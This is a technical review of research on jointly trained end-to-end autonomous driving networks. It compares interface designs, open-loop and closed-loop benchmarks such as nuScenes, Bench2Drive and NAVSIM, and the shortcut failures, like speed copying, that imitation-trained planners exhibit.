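| Version | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, retrained | 0.83 m | 0.40% |
| Without map queries in the motion part | 0.75 m | 0.30% |
| Without the occupancy-based correction | 0.74 m | 0.16% |
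| Without either | 0.53 m | 0.13% |

A numerical optimizer corrects the planner's finished path, moving it away from occupied cells while keeping it close to the original. Since the optimizer runs only after training, the planner never learns to produce paths that suit it. Weng and colleagues found that when several objects are nearby, the optimizer often makes the path zigzag, which takes it further from the human driver's path, and that the optimizer still cannot guarantee that the car avoids a collision.

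Hu and colleagues had found that the same correction reduced collisions. The bug fix and the new scoring may explain the disagreement. The old scoring counted collisions on half-metre cells, the same size as those the correction steers away from, so the correction may have improved the score by avoiding false collisions. In either case, the correction is an interface that joint training did not change.

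The map link is harder to reconcile with the claim that joint training absorbs errors. Training could adjust both ends of this link, so the motion part could in principle have learned to ignore unhelpful map queries. Weng and colleagues attribute the damage to noise in these queries, which came from an early stage of the mapping part. When they passed on filtered queries from the final stage instead, the error was 0.68 m and the collision rate 0.19 per cent, still worse than with no link. Joint training therefore does not always teach a network to discount the noise in a link, at least with the amount of data in nuScenes.

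### Boxes against queries

Weng and colleagues also tested what the planner should receive. When they removed its access to the BEV grid, leaving only the route command, its error rose to 4.66 m. They then restored one source of information at a time, either in compact form (such as boxes or a drawn map) or as queries.

| Source | Compact form | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Motion part | 1.10 m, 0.97% collisions | 0.54 m, 0.14% collisions |
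| Mapping part | 1.59 m, 1.22% | 0.58 m, 0.20% |
| Occupancy part | 3.26 m, 1.85% | 0.78 m, 0.38% |

Queries did better in every comparison, which is the best evidence here that the form of the interface matters. The motion result probably overstates the difference, because the ego query that UniAD's motion module passes to the planner already contains a rough plan, while boxes describe only the traffic. But the other two sources show the same pattern, so the rough plan is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

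Once the planner could read the grid again, further links added little. The complete PARA-Drive therefore has no links between its mapping, motion, occupancy and planning parts, so the tracker's errors can't pass from one part to the next. This design removes most of the interfaces instead of training the network to tolerate their errors, although any flaw in the grid still reaches every part.

The other tasks still matter during training. With a planner that reads only the grid, leaving out the occupancy task raised the average error from 0.57 to 0.82 m, and leaving out motion forecasting raised it to 0.86 m. Leaving out mapping slightly improved the error and collision rate, but the planned points fell in the wrong lane 3.03 per cent of the time instead of 1.20 per cent. With the heads for all three tasks switched off after training, PARA-Drive runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

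### Forecasting from real detections

Forecasting offers a more direct test of interface mismatch, because researchers can compare a forecaster trained on true tracks with one trained on detections. *ForeSight* reports such a comparison on nuScenes. Its forecaster, which uses detections without a separate tracking step, had an average error 1.78 m lower than that of a similar forecaster trained on true track histories. The gain is large, but the comparison changes both the training inputs and the use of a tracker. The test scenes were also chosen to be challenging for forecasting, so the gain could be smaller in ordinary traffic.

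Lidar experiments also favour the joint approach on the whole. In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022) train a network to detect objects' future positions and trace each object back to its present one. The network was more accurate overall than the modular and end-to-end systems they compared it with. *DeTra* (2024) compares a joint model with both kinds of system and uses the same lidar encoder design in all of them, so a stronger encoder cannot explain the differences. The joint model's detection score rose by 2.5 points after the first round of joint refinement, which suggests that solving detection and forecasting together can improve detection.

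An older result, however, shows that joining the tasks does not guarantee improvement. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) compares F2F, a network that directly outputs future detections, with a separate detector followed by a Kalman filter, a standard method for extrapolating motion. F2F did not immediately do better, even with a training schedule 50 per cent longer than that of the separate stages combined. The design and the network's training evidently matter too.

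The scoring can also make a joint system look better than it is. Peri and colleagues built simple baselines that exploit weaknesses in the usual forecasting metrics when the forecaster must also detect the objects. For instance, a forecasting error averaged over detected vehicles can fall if the detector misses the difficult ones. UniAD's forecasting errors cover only vehicles detected within a metre of their true position, and its tracker's reported recall is 0.467. Hu and colleagues add a combined score that accounts for missed and false detections. UniAD scores 0.456 on it, and the two earlier joint networks they compare it with score about 0.22. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* still lists a benchmark with realistic upstream errors as something the field lacks.

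### Closer coupling in newer planners

Several newer planners do more than pass queries down a chain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perception in Plan* that making the whole network differentiable does not by itself tailor perception to planning. Their network starts from candidate paths and gathers image and grid features along them, so the emerging plan determines which features perception uses.

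*UniTeD* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets queries for road users, map elements and the plan exchange information in every layer. During training, the network learns to recover clean versions of all three from noisy ones. The planning queries therefore learn alongside deliberately imperfect perception, which directly trains the network for mismatches between perception and planning.

They test this on NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans on recorded scenes where other road users do not react to the car. The score, out of 100, combines collisions, staying on the road, safety margins, progress and comfort. Moving from a "separate" to a "unified" design raised the score from 84.1 to 88.5 when the planner predicted the path directly, and from 86.7 to 89.5 when it generated the path by removing noise step by step. Using step-by-step noise removal for perception as well raised the score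 to 90.2.

In the comparison behind the gains of 4.4 and 2.8 points, "separate" describes the architecture, not the training. Zhao and colleagues put UniAD in that category, although its parts train together. One baseline, the separate planner with noise removal, may not be a controlled variant of the same network, because its five component scores match those that the paper lists elsewhere for Hydra-MDP++, another published system. The results support closer exchange between perception and planning, but they don't show how much a conventional stack would gain from joint training.

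UniTeD's joint network also had its own mismatch between training and run time. During training, only the queries matched to a true object or path receive much correction. At run time, the network feeds all of its queries into the next round of noise removal, including poor ones it has hardly learned to handle. Replacing the low-confidence queries with fresh starting values raised the score from 88.2 to 90.2, not far short of the 2.8-point gain from unifying the design.

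### How much of the mismatch is gone?

Measuring interface mismatch in planning directly would require three results on the same scenes: a planner trained and tested on true labels, that same planner running on detections, and a jointly trained network. The third result would show how much joint training closes the gap between the first two. None of the UniAD, PARA-Drive or UniTeD experiments includes all three results, so they don't show what percentage of the gap joint training closes.

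For forecasting, *ForeSight*'s nuScenes result suggests that training on detections can remove much of the mismatch. For planning, the evidence is mainly that queries work better than boxes, and it depends on the dataset. PARA-Drive's average error on nuScenes is a third lower than UniAD's, but Zhang and colleagues list nearly equal NAVSIM scores for the two, 84.0 for PARA-Drive and 83.4 for UniAD.

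All of these gains were measured on recorded drives and do not ensure better driving. For the simulator benchmark Bench2Drive, Zhang and colleagues list a larger open-loop error for DriveAdapter (2023), which learns partly by copying an expert's internal features, than for UniAD (1.01 m against 0.73 m). But when the networks drive the simulated car, DriveAdapter scores 64 and UniAD 46.

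## Do jointly trained planners still drive well when their own actions choose their inputs?

Much of the evidence for joint training comes from open-loop tests on nuScenes. Scores on these tests do not depend on how much a planner's own actions would shift the states it encounters.

Many networks also receive the car's current speed, which in nuScenes was set by a human driver who may already have begun to brake. When the network drives the car itself, the speed results from its own earlier plans and doesn't reflect a human's reaction.

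### Planning without cameras

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much the nuScenes score depends on the car's own state. They trained Ego-MLP, a small network that plans without camera images, from the car's current speed, acceleration, heading and route command. It resembles AD-MLP but leaves out the car's past path, because a human driver produced it. They compared Ego-MLP with UniAD and with VAD, a network similar to UniAD that describes the scene with vectors instead of grids. They also counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road.

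| Planner | Average error | Collision rate | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD without the car's own state | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD with it | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without the car's own state | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD with it | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Without the car's own state as input, both camera networks have a larger average error than a rule that always drives straight. When given that state, they roughly match a network with no camera input. Li and colleagues trace this partly to the dataset, since 73.9 per cent of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. The cameras do bring some benefit, since UniAD leaves the road about half as often as Ego-MLP (last column).

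Li and colleagues then disturbed VAD's inputs. Blank images reduced its detection score from 45.5 to zero, but the average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m and the collision rate from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent. Simulated glare, fog, snow and rain all worsened perception, but the collision rate fell slightly. When they halved the speed reading and left the images unchanged, the planning error rose to 3.19 m.

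The blank-image result is more informative than the speed result. Any sensible planner would shorten its path if its speed input were halved, so sensitivity to speed is not a fault in itself. But a planner that hardly changes its path when every camera image is blank cannot have been using the cameras much, at least on these scenes. An open-loop score that barely changes when the planner loses all camera input can't show whether perception gets worse once the network drives.

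Perception helps in turns. When Li and colleagues added a mapping task to a simple planner of their own, its collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent in turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent on straight stretches. The average collision rate rose because turns make up only about 13 per cent of the evaluation scenes.

The road-edge measure is also relevant to the dispute about UniAD's run-time correction. The correction uses an optimizer that has no information about where the road ends. Li and colleagues found that the correction reduced collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent.

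### Bench2Drive and its controller

*Bench2Drive* (Jia et al., 2024) is the closed-loop test that most researchers now use. It runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on 220 short routes, each built around one hazard. The driving score is the percentage of each route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction and averaged over the routes. The success rate is the share of routes the car finishes in time without an infraction.

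At the benchmark's release in June 2024, UniAD had a driving score of 37.72 and a success rate of 9.54 per cent, and VAD had 39.42 and 10.00 per cent. Later papers list 45.81 and 16.36 per cent for UniAD, and 42.35 and 15.00 per cent for VAD. In these later results, UniAD succeeds on three more of the 220 routes than VAD.

The routes are drivable. Qiao, Cao and Liu (2025) note in *nuCarla* that PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that reads the true positions of other vehicles from the simulator, succeeds on 92.27 per cent of them. They attribute the gap between PDM-Lite and end-to-end networks to training data that does little to teach networks useful intermediate features, rather than to end-to-end design itself.

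Part of the gap comes from the test software. Like most such networks, UniAD and VAD output a path, and a controller converts it into steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues found in *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) that Bench2Drive's default controller computes one steering angle from the network's path and another that points at the next target on the route. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, this replaces the network's steering in more than half of all frames. The controller may therefore correct a network that drifts out of its lane, hiding the effects of drift that a closed-loop test should reveal. It can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle, because the angle towards the target is smaller.

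The route targets also differ from those in training. In the training data, the target was about 5 m ahead, and 90 per cent of targets lay between 4.06 and 6.60 m away. In the test, UniAD's target was typically 64.6 m away and jumped by tens of metres at a time.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed the steering override, then also corrected the targets, and measured driving scores on a ten-route subset:

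| Planner | Default test | Without the override | With corrected targets too |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |

A program that ignores every sensor, drives at 5 metres per second and steers towards the route target scores 48.57 under the default test. The default scores of UniAD and VAD on this subset are therefore weak evidence of what either network perceives. UniAD's success rate without the override is zero, but with only ten routes, a single success would raise it by ten percentage points.

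On all 220 routes with both corrections, UniAD scores 37.58 with 10.96 per cent success, and VAD scores 46.18 with 17.89 per cent. The corrections reverse the two networks' ranking. Both are modular end-to-end networks, so joint training alone doesn't explain why only one of them depends on the controller's help.

Newer end-to-end networks do far better. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues re-ran the released version of TFv6, which combines cameras and lidar in a BEV grid, and obtained a driving score of 94.47 and a success rate of 85.91 per cent. In the same set of runs, PDM-Lite, which had access to the simulator's true state, scored 96.59. TFv6 doesn't use the default controller, so the override cannot explain its score, but nobody has yet audited its route targets. In June 2026, the public *Bench2Drive* leaderboard did not list TFv6, and its top entry was another network, AlignDrive, with 89.07.

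A network trained on recorded driving can therefore score within about two points of a planner with perfect information when its own actions determine its inputs. This result holds for routes of roughly 20 seconds, which leave little time for small errors to compound.

### Why UniAD scores 19 on one test and 78 on another

In *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the networks drive through 15 Beijing intersections rebuilt in CARLA, with traffic recorded by roadside cameras. Yu and colleagues selected 800 scenarios, trained the networks on 400 and tested them on the 200 in the validation set. UniAD had the best driving score, 77.62, and succeeded in 47 per cent of scenes. VAD scored 62.29 and succeeded in 35 per cent.

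The other closed-loop results for the two networks vary just as much:

| Test | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, as usually listed | 45.81 | 42.35 |
| Bench2Drive, corrected | 37.58 | 46.18 |
| Bench2Drive-Speed, 48 routes | 18.90 | 40.23 |
| Safety2Drive | 54.40 | 53.7 |
| DriveE2E | 77.62 | 62.29 |

Differences in difficulty explain part of the spread. Bench2Drive consists of edge cases, whereas DriveE2E includes ordinary manoeuvres such as stopping at a red light. In DriveE2E, UniAD stopped at red lights every time but succeeded in only 39 per cent of the scenes that required driving straight through an intersection. Averages can also hide opposite weaknesses. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a set of safety-critical scenarios, UniAD and VAD have almost the same average over eight groups of results, but UniAD scores 65 to VAD's 2 in one group and 38 to VAD's 100 in another.

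The training data also differ. Yu and colleagues retrained both networks on DriveE2E recordings, but they trained UniAD for only one epoch, starting from perception weights supplied with Bench2Drive. They split the data by clip, so a network may have trained on the intersections where it later drove.

Other vehicles in DriveE2E follow their recorded paths and do not react to the tested car. This favours a network that keeps to the human driver's timing over a hesitant one, because the other vehicles left a gap for the human. In one of the failures Yu and colleagues published, VAD accelerated too slowly and the vehicle behind drove into it. A real driver would probably have braked, so collisions like this result from the tested car's behaviour but overstate its consequences.

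The same rate of infractions gives a lower score on a longer route because the penalties multiply. If each infraction multiplies the score by 0.65 and a car commits one per kilometre, it scores 65 on a one-kilometre route and 27 on a three-kilometre route. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) lists VAD at 30.31 on Town05 Long, an older set of CARLA routes, and at 64.29 on another set.

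On DriveE2E, VAD had a smaller open-loop error than UniAD, 0.89 m against 1.08 m, but drove worse in closed loop. AD-MLP, which had looked strong on nuScenes, had an open-loop error of 8.36 m and succeeded in 1 per cent of closed-loop scenes. Open-loop tests on recordings with more turns and traffic thus expose a planner that doesn't perceive its surroundings, but they don't rank the better planners reliably. Yu and colleagues tested UniAD at several stages of training and also found that average open-loop error did not track closed-loop performance. The open-loop collision rate did, though with large fluctuations.

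### Other reasons for failing in closed loop

A low closed-loop score can have causes other than self-induced state shift. A network can fail on the first frame of a route, before its actions have changed anything, because the images look unfamiliar or the planner is poor.

Detectors can perform much worse on unfamiliar images. Yu and colleagues trained a detector on their simulated recordings, where it scored 0.632 for vehicles. On the real images in nuScenes it scored 0.129, compared with 0.591 for the same design trained on nuScenes. They attribute most of the drop to differences between the cameras, and the rest to differences in the surroundings. A network trained on real images and tested in a simulator could lose as much before its own actions have affected its inputs.

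Simulators with more realistic images have a milder form of this difficulty. In *DriveArena* (2024), UniAD drove two routes in Boston and two in Singapore, the cities where nuScenes was recorded, using camera images generated by a learned model. Its individual plans had an average quality score of 0.667, about the same as in the platform's open-loop mode, but its overall driving score, which also reflects how much of the route the car completed, averaged 0.086. Individual plans can evidently look acceptable even when the whole drive fails. But four routes with generated images can't show how much of the failure came from drift rather than the images. HUGSIM, another such simulator, reconstructs recorded scenes so that the car can leave the recorded path. According to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, its score still rates the predicted path, not the path the car drove.

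Delay is another cause, and simulation can hide it. UniAD produces about two plans a second, according to the frame rates reported for the 2024 planner trained without manual 3D labels. At 15 metres per second, a car travels about seven metres between plans. If the simulator pauses while the network computes, the car doesn't travel that distance before the new plan is ready.

There is stronger evidence that the planner is weak. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), who also examined the controller, replaced the planning parts of UniAD and VAD and kept the designs of their perception parts. The driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 45.81 to 74.29 for UniAD and from 42.35 to 75.04 for VAD. No new planner could have gained that much if the original features had lacked the necessary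 information. *Comfortably Stuck* also observes, without giving figures, that UniAD perceives and predicts well but its planner makes little use of the result.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the planner, because the new planner comes with its own controller and so avoids the steering override. A better planner also keeps the car closer to the situations in the recordings. Perception may have worked well with the new planner because the car no longer drifted into places where perception fails.

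Training recordings can be inconsistent. Bench2Drive's standard training data come from Think2Drive, an expert trained by reinforcement learning. In three runs of one hard-braking scenario, Think2Drive's speed varied with a standard deviation of 3.02 metres per second, while PDM-Lite repeated the same speeds exactly. A network that copies Think2Drive therefore learns from different speeds in nearly identical situations. TFv6 learned from a version of PDM-Lite restricted to what the network's own cameras could see, which probably explains part of its lead. Training data can't be the whole explanation, though, because SparseDriveV2 and AlignDrive trained on the same Think2Drive recordings as UniAD and scored about 89.

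### Signs of self-induced shift

Some of the evidence does point to the car's own driving. After Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the route targets, VAD's target lay behind the car in 12.7 per cent of frames, at a distance of 44 to 53 m, because the car had left its route. Nine out of ten training targets were less than seven metres away. VAD's own driving had therefore produced an input far outside its training range. UniAD's rate was only 0.9 per cent, so the size of this effect depends heavily on the network.

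UniAD also spends 46 per cent of its time on Bench2Drive standing still, and VAD 48 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for both TFv6 and PDM-Lite. Li and colleagues found that VAD plans to stay almost stationary when its speed reading is zero. If the version trained for Bench2Drive relies as heavily on its speed reading, one unnecessary stop could lead it to keep the car stopped. But a car also stands still after it has hit something or when an obstacle blocks the road, and the time spent stationary doesn't distinguish these cases.

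NAVSIM v2 comes closest to a direct comparison on real roads. Its first stage scores a plan from the recorded position, and its second scores further plans from altered starting points to test whether the network can recover. The speed-scoring paper lists results for six networks, and all six scored about 10 to 20 points lower in the second stage on keeping a safe time to collision. For LTFv6, a relative of TFv6, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions also fell from 96.6 to 79.9, and the score for staying on the drivable area fell from 86.7 to 75.6.

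This drop is expected from the second bracket, since the same software does worse once the car is off the recorded path. But it is not a pure measure of self-induced shift, because the testers chose the new positions and the network plans only once from each, so errors cannot accumulate. The images were also artificial, because no camera had recorded the view from those positions, and this may account for part of the drop.

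### Measuring perception on the network's own drives

Researchers cannot tell from driving scores whether perception gets worse as the car strays from recorded driving. They would have to compare a network's perception error on its own rollouts with its error on recorded frames. The detector test in *DriveE2E* uses only recorded frames and compares simulated images with real ones, so it does not measure how perception changes in situations caused by the network's own driving.

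CARLA makes the missing comparison feasible because the simulator provides every vehicle's true position. Researchers could run UniAD on the 220 Bench2Drive routes, save its images and detections at every step, and score the detections against the true positions. They could then score the same network on images recorded while PDM-Lite drives the same routes in the same weather with the same cameras. Using one simulator for both removes the difference in image style that made the detector score so poorly on nuScenes.

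The simulator's data includes vehicles hidden behind buildings, and it would be unfair to count those as missed detections. Qiao and colleagues excluded hidden objects from their dataset by placing a second virtual camera at the position of each ordinary one. The second camera gives every object its own pixel value, which let them identify the visible objects. A lorry will also appear larger and closer to a car that has drifted towards it than to the expert, so researchers would have to compare objects at similar distances and with similar occlusion, then plot the error against the car's distance from the expert's path.

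A learned interface has no ground truth to compare with, but retraining can test whether it carries the information the planner needs. Suppose UniAD drives badly once it is a metre off its path. Researchers could freeze the perception part and retrain only the planner on such situations, with PDM-Lite supplying the correct actions. If the car then recovers, the features still carried the information and the original planner failed to use it. If the car does not recover, but does when the same planner receives true positions, the features had lost information the planner needed.

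### A fair comparison of joint and separate training

The closed-loop results also leave open whether joint training improves driving at all. UniAD and TFv6 differ in sensors, expert, planner and controller, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of joint training. DriveAdapter, which learns perception and planning separately, leads UniAD by 18 points on Bench2Drive, but some of that lead may come from copying an expert's internal features rather than from separate training. For TCP-traj, another network on the leaderboard, removing this kind of copying lowers the score from 59.90 to 49.30. A similar drop for DriveAdapter would erase more than half of its lead.

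A controlled test would train five networks on the same recordings, with the same cameras, image encoder, size of planner and controller:

| Network | What the planner receives in training | Does the planning error adjust perception? |
|---|---|---|
| A | True boxes | No |
| B | Detected boxes | No |
| C | Detected boxes | Yes |
| D | Queries | No |
| E | Queries | Yes |

All five networks would drive with their own perception. Network A is the conventional stack, and comparing it with B shows how much retraining the planner alone on real detections reduces interface mismatch. B and C differ only in whether the planning error is also used to train perception, and so do D and E. Network C would have to pass the detector's confidence values to the planner, because applying a threshold to them would block the planning error from reaching perception. For a fair comparison, A and B would have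 to pass on the same values.

Researchers would then measure each network's planning loss on the recorded frames and on its own rollouts, with PDM-Lite labelling both. If C's loss is lower than B's by the same margin in both tests, joint training has improved the planner without changing its exposure to self-induced shift. If the loss rises less from recordings to rollouts for C than for B, joint training has also reduced that shift. If it rises more for C, joint training has made the shift worse.

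To explain a difference between C and B, researchers could also run each network, without letting it steer, on the images from the other's drives. A network that does badly on both sets of images handles unusual situations poorly, while one that does badly only on its own set has driven itself into harder situations than the other network did.

Each network would need several training runs, because the published differences often amount to only a few routes. The driving tests would be practical to run. UniAD takes 103 seconds per scene in DriveE2E, so 200 scenes take just under six hours. Testing three training runs of each of the five networks would take about 86 hours if the others run at a similar speed.

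## Can removing the explicit interface make the shift worse?

The five-network comparison might also show that network E, whose planner reads learned queries, loses more performance between recorded frames and its own rollouts than network C, whose planner reads detected boxes. A list of boxes discards most of the image, including many details that happen to accompany the expert's actions. A wide learned interface can pass those details on, and behaviour cloning rewards the planner for using any detail that predicts what the expert did. Some of these details stop predicting the expert's actions well once the network drives.

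### A light on the dashboard

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two identical networks that learn to drive from video. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well. On the road it drives badly, because the light stays off until the network itself brakes. The second network cannot see the light, so it has to learn when to brake from what is in front of the car, such as a pedestrian.

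This kind of mistake is called causal confusion. The recordings can't expose it, because in them the light and the braking always occur together. Switching the light on by hand would expose it, since the expert would not brake in response. A shortcut lowers the loss on recorded drives and raises it on the network's own drives, so the first bracket improves while the second gets worse.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by giving networks an extra input, the previous action, in simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the symbol had lower error when predicting held-out expert actions but scored fewer points when it played.

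### Braking half as hard as necessary

The car's own speed can mislead a planner in the same way. Suppose again that the car ahead brakes while the self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 53 metres from its intended stopping point. The expert slows at a steady 2.1 metres per second squared. The network's plan gives equal weight to two rules, "keep the current speed" and "brake as hard as the remaining distance requires", so it always brakes half as hard as it should.

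The fault would barely change the score in an open-loop test. On frames from this manoeuvre, the plan's average error over three seconds is at most about 2 m. If one recorded frame in fifty comes from such a manoeuvre, the fault adds at most about 0.04 m to the overall score.

In a closed-loop test, the weak braking leaves the car going too fast for the distance it has left, so the braking it needs keeps rising. With d metres left, the speeds are:

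```
expert:   v = 15 × (d / 53)^(1/2)
network:  v = 15 × (d / 53)^(1/4)
```

| Distance left | Expert's speed | Network's speed | Braking the network needs | Braking it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 m | 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 2.1 m/s² | 1.1 m/s² |
| 26.5 m | 10.6 m/s | 12.6 m/s | 3.0 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 13.3 m | 7.5 m/s | 10.6 m/s | 4.2 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| 3.3 m | 3.8 m/s | 7.5 m/s | 8.5 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² |

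The last row describes a situation missing from the recordings. At 7.5 m/s, the expert had 13 m left, and gentle braking was enough. The network reaches the same speed with 3 m left and needs four times the braking, about as much as the tyres can deliver.

The outcome depends on how the network generalizes. By now the car ahead has stopped, 8.3 metres away. If the network holds its braking at 4.2 metres per second squared, its car stops less than two metres from the other car's bumper. If the network instead responds mainly to the speed reading and brakes as the expert did at 7.5 metres per second, its car hits the other at about 4.6 metres per second. The copied cue has become more misleading as the car has moved away from the recorded situations.

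A planner that takes bounding boxes as input can make this mistake too, since it also receives the car's speed. A learned interface mainly makes this cue harder to remove, because features computed from successive images can still reveal the car's speed even if engineers delete the speed input.

### Introducing the speed late

The opposite failure occurs when the car is stationary. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named it the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In recorded driving, a car waiting at a red light is almost always still waiting in the next frame, so a network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. It then stops too often and has trouble starting again. The researchers observed this in CARLA even though their expert drove well and obeyed the traffic rules.

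Their remedy kept the speed input and added a second task, predicting the car's speed from the image. This task requires the shared perception layers to represent visual signs of a suitable speed, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, and the planner can use those signs too. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that correcting inertia by making the car speed up may also cause collisions, and argues for studying the two failures together.

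The same concern affects how networks are trained today. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from the research lab KE:SAI, describes an open, camera-only network trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data. It identifies late braking, as in the worked example, as a typical result of copying the current speed, which is also called the copycat problem. It also identifies a second shortcut, steering towards the target points that mark the intended route. This is easier than interpreting the images, so a network may do it even when a point lies off the road.

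KE:SAI therefore trains in three stages. The network first learns perception, without speed or target points. In the second stage, a planner that receives the speed learns to drive, still without target points. The third stage adds three target points, but freezes the perception layers and drops each point 91 per cent of the time. About three quarters of the examples in that stage have no target point (0.91³ ≈ 0.75), so the planner still has to rely on the images.

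With the same amount of computing, this order worked better than supplying target points from the start. The comparison concerns target points, so it does not by itself show that delaying the speed input prevents late braking. The planner can still learn to copy the speed in the second stage, but by then it can also use perception features learned without the speed input.

### Looking for shortcuts in a finished planner

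*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit to find out which cues a trained planner uses. The audit combines two measurements for each road user. Influence is how far the plan moves when that road user's query is removed. Physical relevance is a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the road user is in or near the car's path, how soon the two could collide, the type of road user and the detector's confidence.

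The audit flags road users with high influence and low relevance. Each one's score is influence × (1 − relevance), where the largest influence in the frame is scaled to 1. This omits a further term for influence that varies between environments. A parked car well off the path with an influence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.1 scores 0.81, above the threshold of 0.5. A vehicle directly ahead may have more influence, but the audit never flags anything with a relevance of 0.6 or more.

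Guo and colleagues first tested the audit on a synthetic planner with two built-in shortcuts, braking for mailboxes and, in sunny scenes, for billboards. The audit found 89 per cent of the true shortcuts, and 95 per cent of the objects it flagged were true shortcuts. Flagging by influence alone found slightly more, but only 34 per cent of the objects it flagged were true shortcuts, because a good planner also responds strongly to real hazards.

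They then audited SparseDrive on 81 frames from nuScenes. SparseDrive is an end-to-end network whose planner reads a separate query for each road user. Removing a relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%. But removing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed it by 4.8% on average.

That last figure compares a maximum with a mean, so it is weak evidence for the occasional severe confusion that Guo and colleagues infer from it. With about 50 queries in each frame, the largest of many small effects will be well above their average even in a sound planner. Guo and colleagues' stability score is more informative, and implies that removing all the irrelevant road users at once moved the plan by about 0.11 on a normalized scale.

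It's also uncertain whether this reliance does any harm. When Guo and colleagues masked the flagged road users, the average open-loop error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 m and the collision rate from zero to 0.08 per cent. They conclude that open-loop error can't measure the change in what the planner relies on. Another explanation is that some flagged road users carried useful information. Stationary cars in the next lane can't hit anyone, but they may have stopped for a pedestrian crossing in front of them. Only a closed-loop test could distinguish the two explanations, and Guo and colleagues leave that to future work.

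### Compressing what the planner reads

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026), from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, provides the most direct evidence on interface width. Its model starts from PARA-Drive's layout and keeps object detection as the only auxiliary task. Six cameras feed a 100 by 100 BEV grid, which the planner searches by attention. In the uncompressed version, the planner can draw on any of the 10,000 cells.

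They narrowed this interface in two steps. They first hid the outer fifth of the grid on each side, which left 6,000 cells, and then compressed each square patch of cells into a single vector, or token. Patches of four by four cells leave the planner with 375 tokens.

All versions learned from recordings of PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert, and then drove the 220 Bench2Drive routes:

| What the planner reads | Driving score | Success rate | Open-loop error |
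|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cells | 66.86 | 36.36% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 cells, sides hidden only in the test | 71.79 | 41.37% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 cells, sides hidden in training too | 72.40 | 41.97% | 1.53 m |
| 1,500 tokens | 74.98 | 48.18% | 1.43 m |
| 375 tokens | 82.62 | 57.43% | 1.43 m |
| 240 tokens | 66.44 | 40.91% | 1.73 m |

Going from 10,000 cells to 375 tokens raised the driving score by almost 16 points but barely changed the open-loop error. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since repeated runs of the 375-token version had a standard deviation of about one point.

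The second row is the strongest sign that the wide interface did harm. Holtz and colleagues kept the same weights as in the first row but prevented the network from reading the sides of the grid during the test, and it succeeded on about 11 more routes. The information the planner had been taking from those cells therefore made its driving worse on balance.

They suspect that the planner had memorized visual landmarks from the training routes. Without compression, its attention peaks sharply on distant, hidden or irrelevant parts of the grid, and in one example it hardly attends to oncoming traffic. In another, it attends strongly to a red light but drives through it anyway, so attention is only a rough guide to what determines the plan. Every version of the planner also received the car's current speed, so the experiment examines shortcuts in the scene and doesn't test whether the planner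 copies that speed.

A smaller grid does not give the same benefit. When Holtz and colleagues had the network compute a grid of 25 by 25 cells directly from the cameras, the planner again received 375 tokens but scored only 72.18. Collisions with fixed objects and lane departures together became more than seven times as common. They explain that the coarse grid gathers less detail from the images, and that a later layer of the planner no longer has a full-resolution grid to sample along its intended path. The successful version therefore restricts only the planner's view of the scene as a whole, and still gives it fine detail close to its own path.

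The effect on real recordings was much smaller. On NAVSIM, the network scored 86.6 with compression, 85.6 without the merged patches and 85.9 without the hidden sides. A planner has little chance to drift on NAVSIM, which may explain the smaller effect. Simulated training routes may also have more landmarks worth memorizing than a large collection of real drives.

Compression did not eliminate the suspected shortcuts either. The final network, BevAD, combines compression with a generative planner and more training routes, and reaches a driving score of 88.11 and a success rate of 72.73 per cent. Of its failures, 19 per cent involve running a red light. In one, the car sets off on red after the pedestrians have crossed, apparently treating the empty crossing as the signal to go.

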